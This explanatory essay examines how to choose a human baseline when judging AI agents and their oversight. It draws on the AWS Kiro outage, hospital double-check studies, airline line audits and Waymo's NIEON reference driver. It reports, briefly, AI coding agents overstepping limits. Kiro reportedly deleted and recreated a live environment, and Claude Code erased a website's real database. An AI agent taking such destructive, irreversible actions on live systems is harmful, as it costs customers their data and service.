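# Choosing the human baseline for judging AI agents and their oversight

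## What is being compared with what

A human baseline is the human performance or process that an AI system is compared with. Companies, regulators and researchers need one to judge whether an AI agent is fit to act, or whether anyone is watching it closely enough. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by acting on software, files or accounts. For example, a system that logs in, cancels a hotel booking and files the refund claim is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to cancel is not. The baseline might be a rule book, a measured average or whatever the staff did last month, and the choice can determine whether the same agent looks safe or reckless.

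In early 2026, Amazon and the *Financial Times* argued publicly about an outage. Much of their disagreement was about which human baseline to use, though neither side described it that way.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Two months later the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro's solution to the problem it was working on was to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS had given Kiro the same permissions as the engineer running it, and the engineer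 had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a cloud system gives a person or program), and said the same could happen with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It added that no customer had asked about the disruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon had also told the newspaper that the employee had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its rebuttal, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out. The newspaper had also described a second AI-related outage at AWS, but an AWS spokesperson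 told GeekWire that this one happened elsewhere in Amazon.

After the December outage, AWS began requiring peer review before an engineer can access production, the live systems that customers use.

The accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because they use different baselines and can both be sound. Amazon compares Kiro with an engineer who has the same faulty permissions and does the job by hand. That engineer could also have deleted the environment, so by this comparison the use of an agent doesn't explain the deletion. The newspaper's sources compare the event with the usual AWS process, in which a colleague approves the change first. The December arrangement lacked that approval.

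Both arguments are also incomplete. Amazon's argument concerns what an engineer could have done, but it doesn't show how many engineers, asked for a fix, would have chosen to wipe a live environment. On frequency, the company said only that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. The newspaper's sources cited a rule, but that doesn't show how often engineers with such permissions got a second approval when they worked by hand. If AWS had to make peer review mandatory for production access after December, some production access had gone without it before, quite possibly for people working by hand as well as for agents. The Decoder argues that safeguards added only after an incident are hard to reconcile with the claim that the user was simply at fault. That seems right too, since a missing check is a fault in the arrangement, and it would be odd to blame it entirely on either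 the engineer or the agent.

A 2012 accident at AWS supports part of each side's argument. On Christmas Eve, a developer ran a maintenance process against the live data of the company's load-balancing service, which spreads traffic across customers' servers, and deleted part of that data without noticing. AWS took almost 24 hours to restore normal operation. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) traces the accident to a few developers' permanent access, which should have required approval each time. AWS reinstated the approval requirement and judged that it would have prevented the deletion. Amazon is therefore right that a person can cause such an accident without AI. But the company already knew in 2012 that missing approval could lead to one, and it described per-access approval as a protection it used across all its services.

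Accidents can also happen when people follow an approved procedure. In 2017 an authorised employee using an established playbook mistyped one input to a command and removed far too many servers from S3, the AWS storage service, which took more than four hours to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that the company changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block removals that would take a subsystem below the minimum it needs. We can't calculate an error rate from either accident, because a post-mortem leaves out the days when engineers with the same access did no harm.

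### The terms

Oversight means the checks that people or systems apply to work while it is being done or afterwards: approval, review, monitoring, and the power to stop or reverse it. Examples are the second signature on a large company cheque and a bank's phone call about a strange card payment.

A café can illustrate the remaining terms. Its written rule requires staff to measure the fridge temperature every four hours and record it on a sheet. This is work-as-imagined, meaning work as managers, designers and procedure writers suppose people do it. On busy days, the closing shift fills in the whole column from memory. This is work-as-done, meaning work as people actually do it. An outsider can learn about work-as-done only from observation or records, and in this café only from observation, because the staff make up the records. The owner is now considering an automatic sensor. The counterfactual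 process is what would happen without the sensor, which here is more columns filled in from memory. An owner who instead compares the sensor with faithful four-hourly measuring is also using a human baseline, but not one that exists in this café.

Anyone who wants to improve work needs to think about how people should do it, as Hollnagel points out in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done*. The paired terms exist to keep that picture separate from the work itself. For example, AWS's (2021) comments to NIST, the US standards agency, include an article by one of its engineers on how the company releases software. According to the article, every change going to production needs a review and a team member's approval, and the automated release pipeline blocks any change that lacks them. This may be accurate for changes that go through the pipeline. But an engineer with direct permissions on a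 live system can bypass it, as the developer did in 2012, so a reader who took the article for a full account of how AWS changes its systems would set the human baseline too high. Studies of real work find similar gaps in many other trades.

A baseline can also be too high when it assumes human work that nobody would have done. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning in the team that runs Kiro's servers. An agent with read-only access to the AWS accounts posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. According to Somarouthu, a human investigation would not have started at that hour. The fair comparison is therefore with a ticket left waiting, not with a rested expert. This is a single incident, reported by the team about its own product, but plenty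 of night-time and backlog work is probably similar.

### Work, oversight and whole arrangements

People who argue about whether an agent is "better than a human" tend to slide between three comparisons.

A comparison of work compares an agent's output with a person's on the same task, before anyone checks either. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones as in the human-written ones. The analysis is about a year old, and the models have improved a good deal since. Even when it was new, a company could not have used it to work out how many faults would reach its customers, because that depends on the company's checks.

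A comparison of oversight uses the same agent under different supervision. Alexey Grigorev, the coder in Nolan's title, let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code plan and execute changes to a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop had made it unclear which systems were live, and the agent erased the site's real database. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and concluded that handing over the whole job had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. Claude Code has settings that make it ask permission first, so the useful comparison is between the same agent with those settings on and off.

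Human performance matters in this comparison too, because the person who gives permission may not read the request. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". TechTarget reports on a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. A company that compares an automated check with "a human in the loop" should know whether that human actually reviews what they approve.

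A comparison of whole arrangements sets the agent and its checks against the worker and the worker's checks. The newspaper's sources made this comparison when they mentioned the missing second approval. In a way, so did Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, who told TechTarget that "AI or not", nothing should have that much access without peer review. Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" belongs to the comparison of work. It may be correct there, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the arrangement.

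### One software change, three verdicts

Suppose an online shop regularly deletes old customer records from its live database. The dangerous mistake is entering a wrong date or table name, which deletes records the shop still needs. The figures here are invented and cover 1,000 of these deletion jobs.

| Who does the job, and who checks it | Dangerous mistakes | Stopped by the checks | Reach the live database |
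|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer; a colleague reviews, as colleagues really do | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Engineer; a colleague reviews, exactly as the procedure prescribes | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Agent; the engineer who started it approves each step | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Agent works on a copy; a colleague compares the copy with the original before release | 30 | 21 | 9 |

On work alone, the engineer makes 20 mistakes and the agent makes 30, so a manager who stops there keeps the agent out. On oversight, the copy stops 21 of the agent's 30 mistakes and step-by-step approval stops 6. This comparison shows how to run the agent if the shop uses one, but not whether the shop should use one. On whole arrangements, the agent with the copy lets 9 mistakes through, compared with 14 for the existing human process. The shop is therefore better off with the agent, provided it also adopts the copy. With step-by-step approval,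 the agent would let 24 mistakes through and leave the shop worse off than it is now.

One obvious objection is that the engineer could work on a copy too. If the check caught the same share of the engineer's mistakes, only 6 would reach the live database, fewer than under either agent arrangement, and the improvement would be due to the check. AWS made this kind of repair after the S3 outage when it built a limit into the tool, which works no matter who types the command. Whether 6 is the right baseline depends on what the shop would actually do. The counterfactual is 6 if the shop will introduce the copy for its engineers next month regardless. If the idea has sat on a to-do list for four years, the counterfactual is 14, and the lower figure is a reason to give the engineers a copy.

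A change in volume can also reverse the result of the comparison. Nine mistakes per thousand is better than 14, but if the agent makes the job so easy that the shop runs 2,000 deletions where it used to run 1,000, 18 mistakes get through in the same period instead of 14. Companies easily miss this. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan that a rise in throughput is very easy to measure, but its later effects are not.

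### How a wrong baseline does harm

A manager at the shop who trusts the written procedure compares the agent's 9 with the procedure's 2 and rejects the agent. The manager thinks this is the careful choice, but the shop stays at 14, and customers lose more records than they would have with the agent.

It is just as easy to underestimate people. Suppose another manager has heard a lot about careless engineers and rubber-stamp reviews, and guesses that people make 40 dangerous mistakes in 1,000 jobs and that their colleagues stop 10, leaving 30. An agent that leaves 24 under step-by-step approval then looks like an improvement. In fact, the number of mistakes that get through has risen from 14 to 24, and the manager can excuse lost records by saying that people delete things too.

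In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Corey Quinn, a long-time commentator on AWS, accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pressing those who remain to use AI tools, and then blaming them for supervising the tools badly. Amazon did press staff to use AI; Engadget reports that its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for the AI tool Kiro. Quinn's article is a gleeful opinion piece, but he also grants that Amazon's outages are not unusually frequent or severe, which counts in the company's favour in any comparison of results.

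A separate run of outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026 raised the same difficulty in a subtler form. Amazon said that in one of them an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI and that no AI-written code was involved in any of the incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a CNBC report that a senior vice president had nonetheless written to staff about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop; Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The outage does not count against the agent in a comparison of work, because a person made the change. It might count against the agent in a comparison of whole arrangements, depending on whether the engineer, without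 the tool, would have opened the same wiki page and made the same mistake or would have noticed how old the page was and asked someone.

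## How real work departs from written procedure

Whether that engineer would have trusted the old wiki page or asked a colleague depends on how people at Amazon actually work, and we can't learn that from a rule book. Ergonomists, who study how well work and equipment suit the people doing the work, have gathered evidence on such questions since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in factories, aircraft and hospitals. Their findings show how much a written procedure can differ from the human process that an AI agent would replace, and which records obscure the difference.

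### From aptitude tests to four kinds of work

The distinction between prescribed and real work grew partly out of disappointing aptitude tests. *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity* (Daniellou, 2005) describes how psychologists in France tested railway workers and selected adults for training courses just before and after the Second World War. To validate the railway tests, a researcher, Pacaud, had to watch people work. At a training centre, the neuropsychologist Ombredane and the statistician Faverge found that the tests did not match real tasks. In 1955 they published *L'analyse du travail*, in which Ombredane separated what a task requires from how the people observed actually meet its requirements.

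French-speaking ergonomists came to distinguish prescribed work, which is what workers are told to do, from real work, which is what they actually do. *Ficção e realidade do trabalho operário*, by Daniellou, Laville and Teiger, uses 15 years of examples from a Paris laboratory to compare what planning offices expected with what workers did in the factory. Ergonomists long treated the two terms as opposites, but Daniellou notes that they later came to see the prescription as part of the real work, since workers have to deal with it. For example, a nurse who needs a second signature has to find a colleague, whether or not the two of them then carry out the check.

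Hollnagel traces work-as-imagined and work-as-done back to the 1955 book and gives a reason the gap persists. People who plan their own day quickly notice when the plan fails and change it, but people who plan someone else's work, at another time and place, rarely get that feedback. Managers have traditionally assumed that the plan is right and that the practice is a less effective version of it. Hollnagel finds this attitude in early "scientific management" and its modern descendants. *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, by Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, uses the terms without assuming that either side is right. That approach makes sense here too, because some departures from procedure keep people safe and others are negligent.

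Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who works in European aviation, divides work further into four varieties in *Whose Work is it Anyway?* (2019): work-as-imagined, work-as-prescribed, work-as-disclosed and work-as-done. In the café from the previous section, the written rule is work-as-prescribed, and the owner's belief that the staff follow it is work-as-imagined. The completed temperature sheet is work-as-disclosed, which covers whatever people say or write about work.

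What people say about work, or work-as-disclosed, deserves its own name because it makes up so much of the evidence about work. In *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (2020), Shorrock gives several reasons why it tends to differ from what people do, or work-as-done. The speaker may not know the work well, may find it hard to explain, or may fear the consequences of explaining it. Shorrock argues that people rely on stand-ins for work-as-done in practically every attempt to understand or redesign work. A company that chooses a human baseline for an agent will usually rely on one too.

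### Rules to obey and rules to use

People tend to react to a gap between procedure and practice in one of two ways. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) links each reaction to a view of what procedures are.

On the rule-following view, a procedure is the safest way to do a job because it is the best thought out. Applying it takes little thought because it specifies what to do in each situation, so managers should teach the rules and enforce them. As evidence for this view, a 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as the primary factor in almost 100 accidents, and many people credit standard procedures with much of commercial aviation's safety.

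On the judgement view, a procedure is a resource that people must adapt to each case, because its author could not foresee every case. Dekker's example is the checklist that pilots complete before landing. Most items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear, and a computer could trigger them. Yet when Dekker wrote, no airliner had fully automated the list, because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities. Managers who hold this view investigate why practice departs from the rule and train people to judge when to adapt.

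Dekker's best argument against the rule-following view is that accident figures, like the AWS post-mortems, leave out the days when nothing goes wrong. People break rules on those days too, and without counting how often, nobody can tell whether breaking rules makes accidents more likely. Dekker also gives cases in which following the rules does harm. Workers can cripple an employer without striking by following every rule. In the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in the United States, the firefighters who died were, in Dekker's account, those who kept carrying their tools as required. These cases show that rules can be impractical or even deadly, but not how often they are.

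Dekker also describes a difficulty with the judgement view. In 1998 the crew of a passenger jet smelled burning after take-off and later reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The aircraft crashed into the sea near Halifax, Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. The crash shows that people can be blamed for rigidity if they follow a rule that doesn't fit, and for the violation if they improvise and fail, though it doesn't show that the co-pilot's plan would have worked. Telling everyone to comply more strictly reduces failed improvisation but increases failures from following rules that don't fit.

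Hale and Borys, who reviewed research on safety rules in 2013, recommended combining the two views. This seems right, partly because some rules matter more than others. When two people are required to check a dose separately, checking it together defeats the purpose, however good their judgement, whereas changing the order of routine tasks may do no harm. The choice of view also affects how a company scores an agent. An agent that carries out every written step will score higher than the staff on the rule-following view, but it may do worse than they do in cases the steps do not fit.

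### Why people leave the procedure

Aircraft line maintenance, the servicing that mechanics do between flights, combines most of the usual reasons for departing from written procedure. A mechanic may lack the right tool or part, or the aircraft may be far from its base. An aircraft with a long list of faults may have to leave again within half an hour. According to Dekker, supervisors take a mechanic's signature as proof that the mechanic followed the procedures, while mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the shortages. Mechanics teach one another unofficial methods and keep their own notes, and senior managers value those who are best at getting the job done this way without acknowledging how they do it.

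Workers depart from written procedure partly because their goals conflict. Airlines can measure punctuality much more easily than they can measure how much safety a mechanic gave up to achieve it. A shortage of time can also make full compliance impossible for anyone. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011) describes a Canadian planning method that adds up the average time each day's patients will need from nurses. Some hospitals that used it found that they had too few nurses for the listed tasks. Nurses in such a hospital have to skip or shorten some tasks, and the written procedure doesn't show which ones.

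Other rules fit the work poorly. Rule writers often plan for the worst case, which doesn't occur on most days. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) points out that they also tend to write for one task at a time, although people usually have several under way. Rasmussen, an engineer who spent decades on industrial risk, concluded that rules "practically speaking are never followed to the letter", and cited repeated findings that people modified instructions even in nuclear power stations. On one English children's ward, a nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler alone, but needed a second nurse if the inhaler was attached to a yellow spacer, a tube that makes it easier to use. The nurses thought the list of what needed a second nurse was illogical, but they put up with it.

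Workers also depart from procedure for worse reasons. In *Catching them at it*, a study of road maintenance crews, Iszatt-White (2007) distinguished dangers that remain even when a crew follows best practice from dangers whose known outcomes people underestimate. A worker may be right to skip a precaution because it wouldn't help, but may be wrong to skip it because the harm seems remote, and an observer at the roadside sees the same behavior in both cases.

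People also change their methods as their workload changes. A 1972 study summarised in the ILO Encyclopaedia found that air traffic controllers switched strategies as traffic grew, apparently to keep the load bearable while still doing what the job required. A human baseline measured during a quiet period may therefore not show how people work when they are busiest, when they might most want an agent's help.

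### How departures become normal

Rasmussen explains why the gap between procedure and practice tends to widen. Managers press for lower cost, and workers look for less effort. Both try small changes in how they work and keep those that save money or effort. Over time these choices push the whole organisation toward the limit of safe performance, although nobody has decided to go there. Several layers of protection can make this drift harder to see, because skipping one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. The permanent access that a few AWS developers had in 2012 fits this pattern, because it did no visible harm until one of them ran a process against live data.

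In a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the social side of this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers had seen damaged seals on boosters from flights that returned safely, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. People who join after a departure has been accepted learn it as the normal way to work. Members of the group then see themselves as complying, and they do meet the group's own standard.

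Rasmussen argued largely from accidents, including the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, where separate decisions about ship design, cargo, passengers and scheduling had each saved money and together made the capsizing possible. Dekker's complaint about accident statistics also applies here, because the argument leaves out organisations that drifted a little and stopped. It is still a convincing account of how drift can happen. Dekker notes that practice can take a long time to settle after new technology arrives, and that it probably settles at some distance from the rules. A company that measures how carefully its staff approve an agent's actions in the first month may therefore learn little about how carefully they will do so in the twelfth month.

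### Two signatures, one check

The most detailed numbers come from a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Its policy required two nurses to check most medicines independently before a child received them. In an independent check, the second person works from the original source without seeing the first person's result. The second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the calculation and several other points, and neither nurse was to tell the other the details. In a primed check, the first person has already shared information that may influence the second, such as the drug's name and the amount. The second nurse may then see what the first has led them to expect.

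For 22 weeks in 2016, seven trained observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed 298 nurses, more than 95% of the nursing staff on nine wards. They recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children and noted how the nurses checked each one. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the observers' record with the child's chart to find errors.

The policy made a double-check mandatory for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1.0%) independently, even though the policy set out the steps for both nurses, stressed independence and included a flow chart. They gave 3,296 (92.5%) a primed check and the remaining 231 (6.5%) an incomplete check or none. A double-check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses made one for 416.

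| | Double-check mandatory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses double-checked, nearly all primed | 3,332 | 416 |
| Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Odds ratio for a more severe error (95% confidence interval) | 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) |

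An odds ratio of 1 means that double-checked doses had the same odds of an error as other doses, and a ratio below 1 means they had lower odds. The ratios are adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and setting. The error rates look high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. Recent estimates suggest that only 1% to 2.6% of children's medication errors cause any harm.

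Where the hospital required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between checking and fewer or milder errors. Where nurses chose to check, errors were fewer and less severe. Checks may work when people want them, but this observational study can't establish that, because the nurses themselves decided which doses to check. Those who chose to check tended to have less than two years' experience and were less likely to be multitasking. They may also have been more careful in ways that nobody recorded, and the study's adjustment for 13 characteristics could not account for those differences.

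The same caution applies to the mandatory checks. If nurses mostly skipped the check on easy doses, the two groups could have similar error rates even though the check helped. The comparison group was also small, at 231 doses, and the confidence interval is consistent with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The study detected no benefit from mandatory checks as nurses actually made them, but this doesn't show that those checks are useless. It could not establish anything about independent checks, because the observers saw only 43 of them among all 5,140 doses.

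Experiments can avoid the problem of who chooses to check, though the best-known one is small. Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned pairs of nurses to single-check or double-check in a simulation with planted errors. Of the 21 pairs told to double-check, 7 found the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 told to single-check. A second person seems to help, but most pairs missed the errors either way. Poor checking is one likely reason. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training simulation on opioid safety, staff carried out a median of 1 of the 7 items in the double-check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had a chance to catch 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

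Research on real wards is just as mixed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double-check and 2.98 without. That study's researchers doubted that the difference was important for patients. The error rates in Sydney were more than two hundred times higher. Better nursing can hardly explain that, so most of the gap must come from what each team counted as an error and how hard it looked. A human error rate from one study and an agent's error rate from another may differ for the same reasons.

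*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why nurses prime each other. Sutherland, a children's pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England, and the team also interviewed staff. Most medicines needed an independent second check, but nurses completed very few. One nurse described the usual primed check, in which the first nurse holds up a bottle, names the drug and the amount needed, and the colleague says yes or no. The researchers called the checks "performative at best". The rule required two signatures, and priming let nurses get them when they had too few people and too little time. Some nurses also thought a full check was pointless for a familiar child whose dose had not changed for three shifts.

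Managers knew of the doubts. A medication safety officer said that the hospital had asked its children's service whether to drop the two-nurse requirement for medicines given by mouth, and the service had flatly refused. The researchers did not measure whether primed checks let more errors through, and a single observer on three wards can't show how common such checks are elsewhere. But the pattern closely matches the one in Sydney. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found similar reasons for skipping or weakening the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. It cites observational studies in which nurses performed between about 50% and almost 100% of required double-checks, though even where the rate was near 100%, most of the checks may have been primed.

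Each check in Sydney took the checking nurse 6.4 minutes on average. The researchers estimated that the checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day, at a cost of about A$2.7 million a year. The hospital was paying for independent checks, but the nurses were doing primed ones. If it considered using an AI system as the second checker, the baseline to beat would be the primed check at its actual cost.

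The English wards also relied on parents, whose help no procedure mentioned. Parents gave medicines and passed information between medical teams. When a child on warfarin, a blood thinner, came to a ward where nobody had experience with the drug, a parent supplied the full treatment records and did all the monitoring and testing. A manager who listed the ward's tasks by job title would miss this work, as would someone designing a system to take over those tasks.

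### Watching ordinary flights

Airlines have observed normal work on a much larger scale. In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots practised on ordinary flights what a multi-day course on crew coordination had taught them. University of Texas researchers observed 480 flights (Flight Safety Foundation, 2005). According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, analysts soon realised that existing data did not adequately show whether crews followed standard procedures.

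This work led to the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). An expert observer rides in the cockpit of a scheduled flight and records the threats the crew meets (such as bad weather or a malfunction), the errors it makes, and how it handles both. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) stress in *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* that crews face no penalty for anything the observer sees.

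In IranAir's first audit, which covered 132 flights, crews met at least one threat on 73% of flights, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. It also reports, apparently from the same audit, that observers recorded at least one crew error on 94% of flights and as many as 20 on a single flight. These errors didn't necessarily make the flights dangerous. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) start from the premise that crews make errors every day and that what matters is how they deal with them. But the 94% figure rules out one popular baseline, the professional who makes no mistakes.

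LOSA covers ordinary flights, so it can supply the count that Dekker found missing from accident investigations. By the time the Flight Safety Foundation published *Intentionally Noncompliant*, the LOSA Collaborative had gathered more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. Crews often broke standard procedures on purpose, as Dekker would expect. But crews that did so were two to three times more likely to make other, unintended errors or to mismanage threats. Undesired aircraft states were also more common on flights where crews broke procedure more often.

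Flights had about the same average number of threats however often the crew broke procedure, which is evidence against the idea that difficult flights force crews both to break rules and to make mistakes. But the crews may differ. A careless captain might skip checklists and also handle bad weather poorly, without the one causing the other, so these observations can't show that stricter compliance would prevent the errors. They do make it hard to argue that deliberate departures from procedure are mostly a sign of expertise, at least in a cockpit. Mechanics who are short of parts and time may be in a different position from pilots who have a checklist in front of them.

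### What each method misses

Auditing signatures is the cheapest way for an organisation to check how its people work, but a signature doesn't show that they followed the procedure as intended. In Sydney, if the nurses signed for every double-check they completed, an auditor would have found that they complied for 93.5% of the mandatory doses. Observers found that they carried out the check as the policy intended for 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues warn that many studies of double-checking have the same flaw, because the researchers count a documented second check as a real one.

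Interviews can explain why people do what they do better than records can, as with the nurse who saw no reason to recheck an unchanged dose. They are less reliable on what people do or how well they do it, because people misremember and tend to make their past actions sound more rational than they were. In a study of power-station start-ups described in the ILO Encyclopaedia, interviews and questionnaires showed that operators knew less theory than engineers and sometimes misunderstood how the plant's variables were connected. Yet the two groups performed almost equally well, partly because the operators checked more often. Someone relying only on interviews would probably have underrated the operators. Surveys have the same weaknesses. The 48% of developers who said they always check AI-written code before committing it were describing their own behavior, so the true share may well be lower.

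Event logs don't depend on memory, and they cover every shift. But Helmreich and colleagues point out that flight recorders reliably show airlines what happened, not why. A log also contains only what its designers chose to record. If a code-review system records that someone approved a long change 40 seconds after receiving it, a manager may suspect that they didn't read it, but a gap of 40 minutes wouldn't prove that they did. On a ward, an electronic record can show that a nurse overrode a barcode scanner, but not whether the barcode was unreadable or the nurse was in a hurry.

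Direct observation comes closest to capturing work-as-done, but it takes a lot of time. One analysis of what anaesthetists have to do took more than 100 hours in the operating theatre, plus interviews. Observers also miss what happens when they are away. The Sydney team watched only between seven in the morning and ten at night, so its results don't cover overnight work.

People behave differently when someone is watching, which is the best-known weakness of observation. LOSA reduces this effect through voluntary participation, observers whom the crews trust, and joint sponsorship by management and the pilots' association. In Sydney, the observers practised on the wards for weeks before the study so that the nurses had time to get used to them. Neither approach can remove the effect entirely. Watched people tend to follow rules more closely and take more care, so the real error rate is probably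 higher than the observed one, and the real share of independent checks is probably no higher than 1.0%. Even so, a surprising amount of bad practice continues under observation, perhaps because people no longer regard it as bad.

A company that judges AI agents and employees by their records will compare them unfairly. An agent acts through software, so the company can log every command it runs. Much of what employees do leaves only a signature, even when the check they signed for was just a glance. The agent's full log will therefore show nearly all of its departures from procedure, while the employees' signed forms will show almost none of theirs.

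## Candidate human baselines

Even a company with equally full records of its agent and its employees has to choose which human performance to judge the agent against, and there are seven main candidates. Suppose a firm pays supplier invoices, and its costliest mistake is sending money to a fraudster who has emailed "new bank details".

The baseline of the written procedure followed perfectly is the results the firm would get if staff carried out every prescribed step on every invoice, including phoning the supplier before changing an account number. Comparing the agent with this baseline shows whether it does what the firm has promised its auditors. An ideal performer is an imaginary clerk who is never tired, rushed or interrupted, and a comparison with that clerk shows how many losses better attention could prevent. A careful and competent performer has the skills the job requires and takes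 the care that other people can reasonably expect. Comparing the agent with this performer is close to asking, as a court would, whether a person who did the same thing would be at fault.

The average performer is the mean result across a stated population, such as all accounts clerks in the country, including those who are distracted or unwell. This baseline is useful for judging whether replacing such people in large numbers would reduce losses. The process as practised in this organisation is measured by the errors that the firm's own three clerks and their checks let through, at busy month-ends as well as on quiet days. The firm can use this baseline to judge whether its losses would rise or fall if it switched to the agent now.

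The best feasible alternative is the best arrangement the firm could realistically put in place for similar money. It may be a repaired human process, for example the same clerks using payment software that blocks a changed account number until someone logs the phone call. Comparing the agent with this baseline shows whether it is a good use of the money or only better than a bad status quo. The last candidate is leaving the task undone. Probably nobody at the firm searches last year's payments for duplicates. If an agent did, the firm would have to ask whether the duplicates it found justified the false alarms and the access it needed.

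The counterfactual process can be any of the last three. As with the online shop's deletions, it is the repaired process only if the firm would make the repair anyway.

Developers and regulators have made several of these baselines unusually precise for automated driving.

### An always attentive driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tests its driving software against a reference model, which is a constructed performer used as the standard in place of measured human performance. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone brakes or steers away. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* defines the NIEON driver as one who is neither sleepy nor intoxicated and who looks at the road ahead through the windscreen during the conflict.

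*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses the model. A test begins when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. The simulated human enters the conflict the same way Waymo's software did. Analysts start timing the simulated human's response when events first violate what the driver expected, whereas in a laboratory they could start when a light flashes.

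The response time depends on how quickly the surprise develops. The time from its onset to its end is the ramp-up time, and the model uses a straight line:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Waymo fitted this line to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. Suppose, for example, that a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.6. If the car ahead brakes suddenly and the ramp-up takes 0.5 seconds, the simulated driver responds after 0.8 seconds. If a car drifts slowly across the lane line and the ramp-up takes 2 seconds, the simulated driver responds after 1.7 seconds.

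The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever is best. It calculates whether the vehicles collide and how likely a serious injury is. Waymo's software passes if it has no more collisions and no more serious injuries than NIEON within each group of similar scenarios, though it may do worse in a single scenario.

Waymo says that the NIEON driver "simply does not exist in the human population". Everyone looks away from the road sometimes, if only to adjust the controls. A sober driver who is watching the road may resemble NIEON for a few minutes, but nobody does for a whole year. NIEON's reflexes are ordinary, because Waymo fitted them to real people. Its attention is superhuman, and so is its choice of manoeuvre, because a real driver has to choose without seeing how the alternatives would end.

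The value of *a* determines how strict the test is. Kusano and colleagues compare changing it to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. Adding 0.2 seconds to *a* would let a car at 30 mph travel almost three metres further before the simulated driver reacted. A company that sets *a* for its own test can make the test much easier without changing the model's name.

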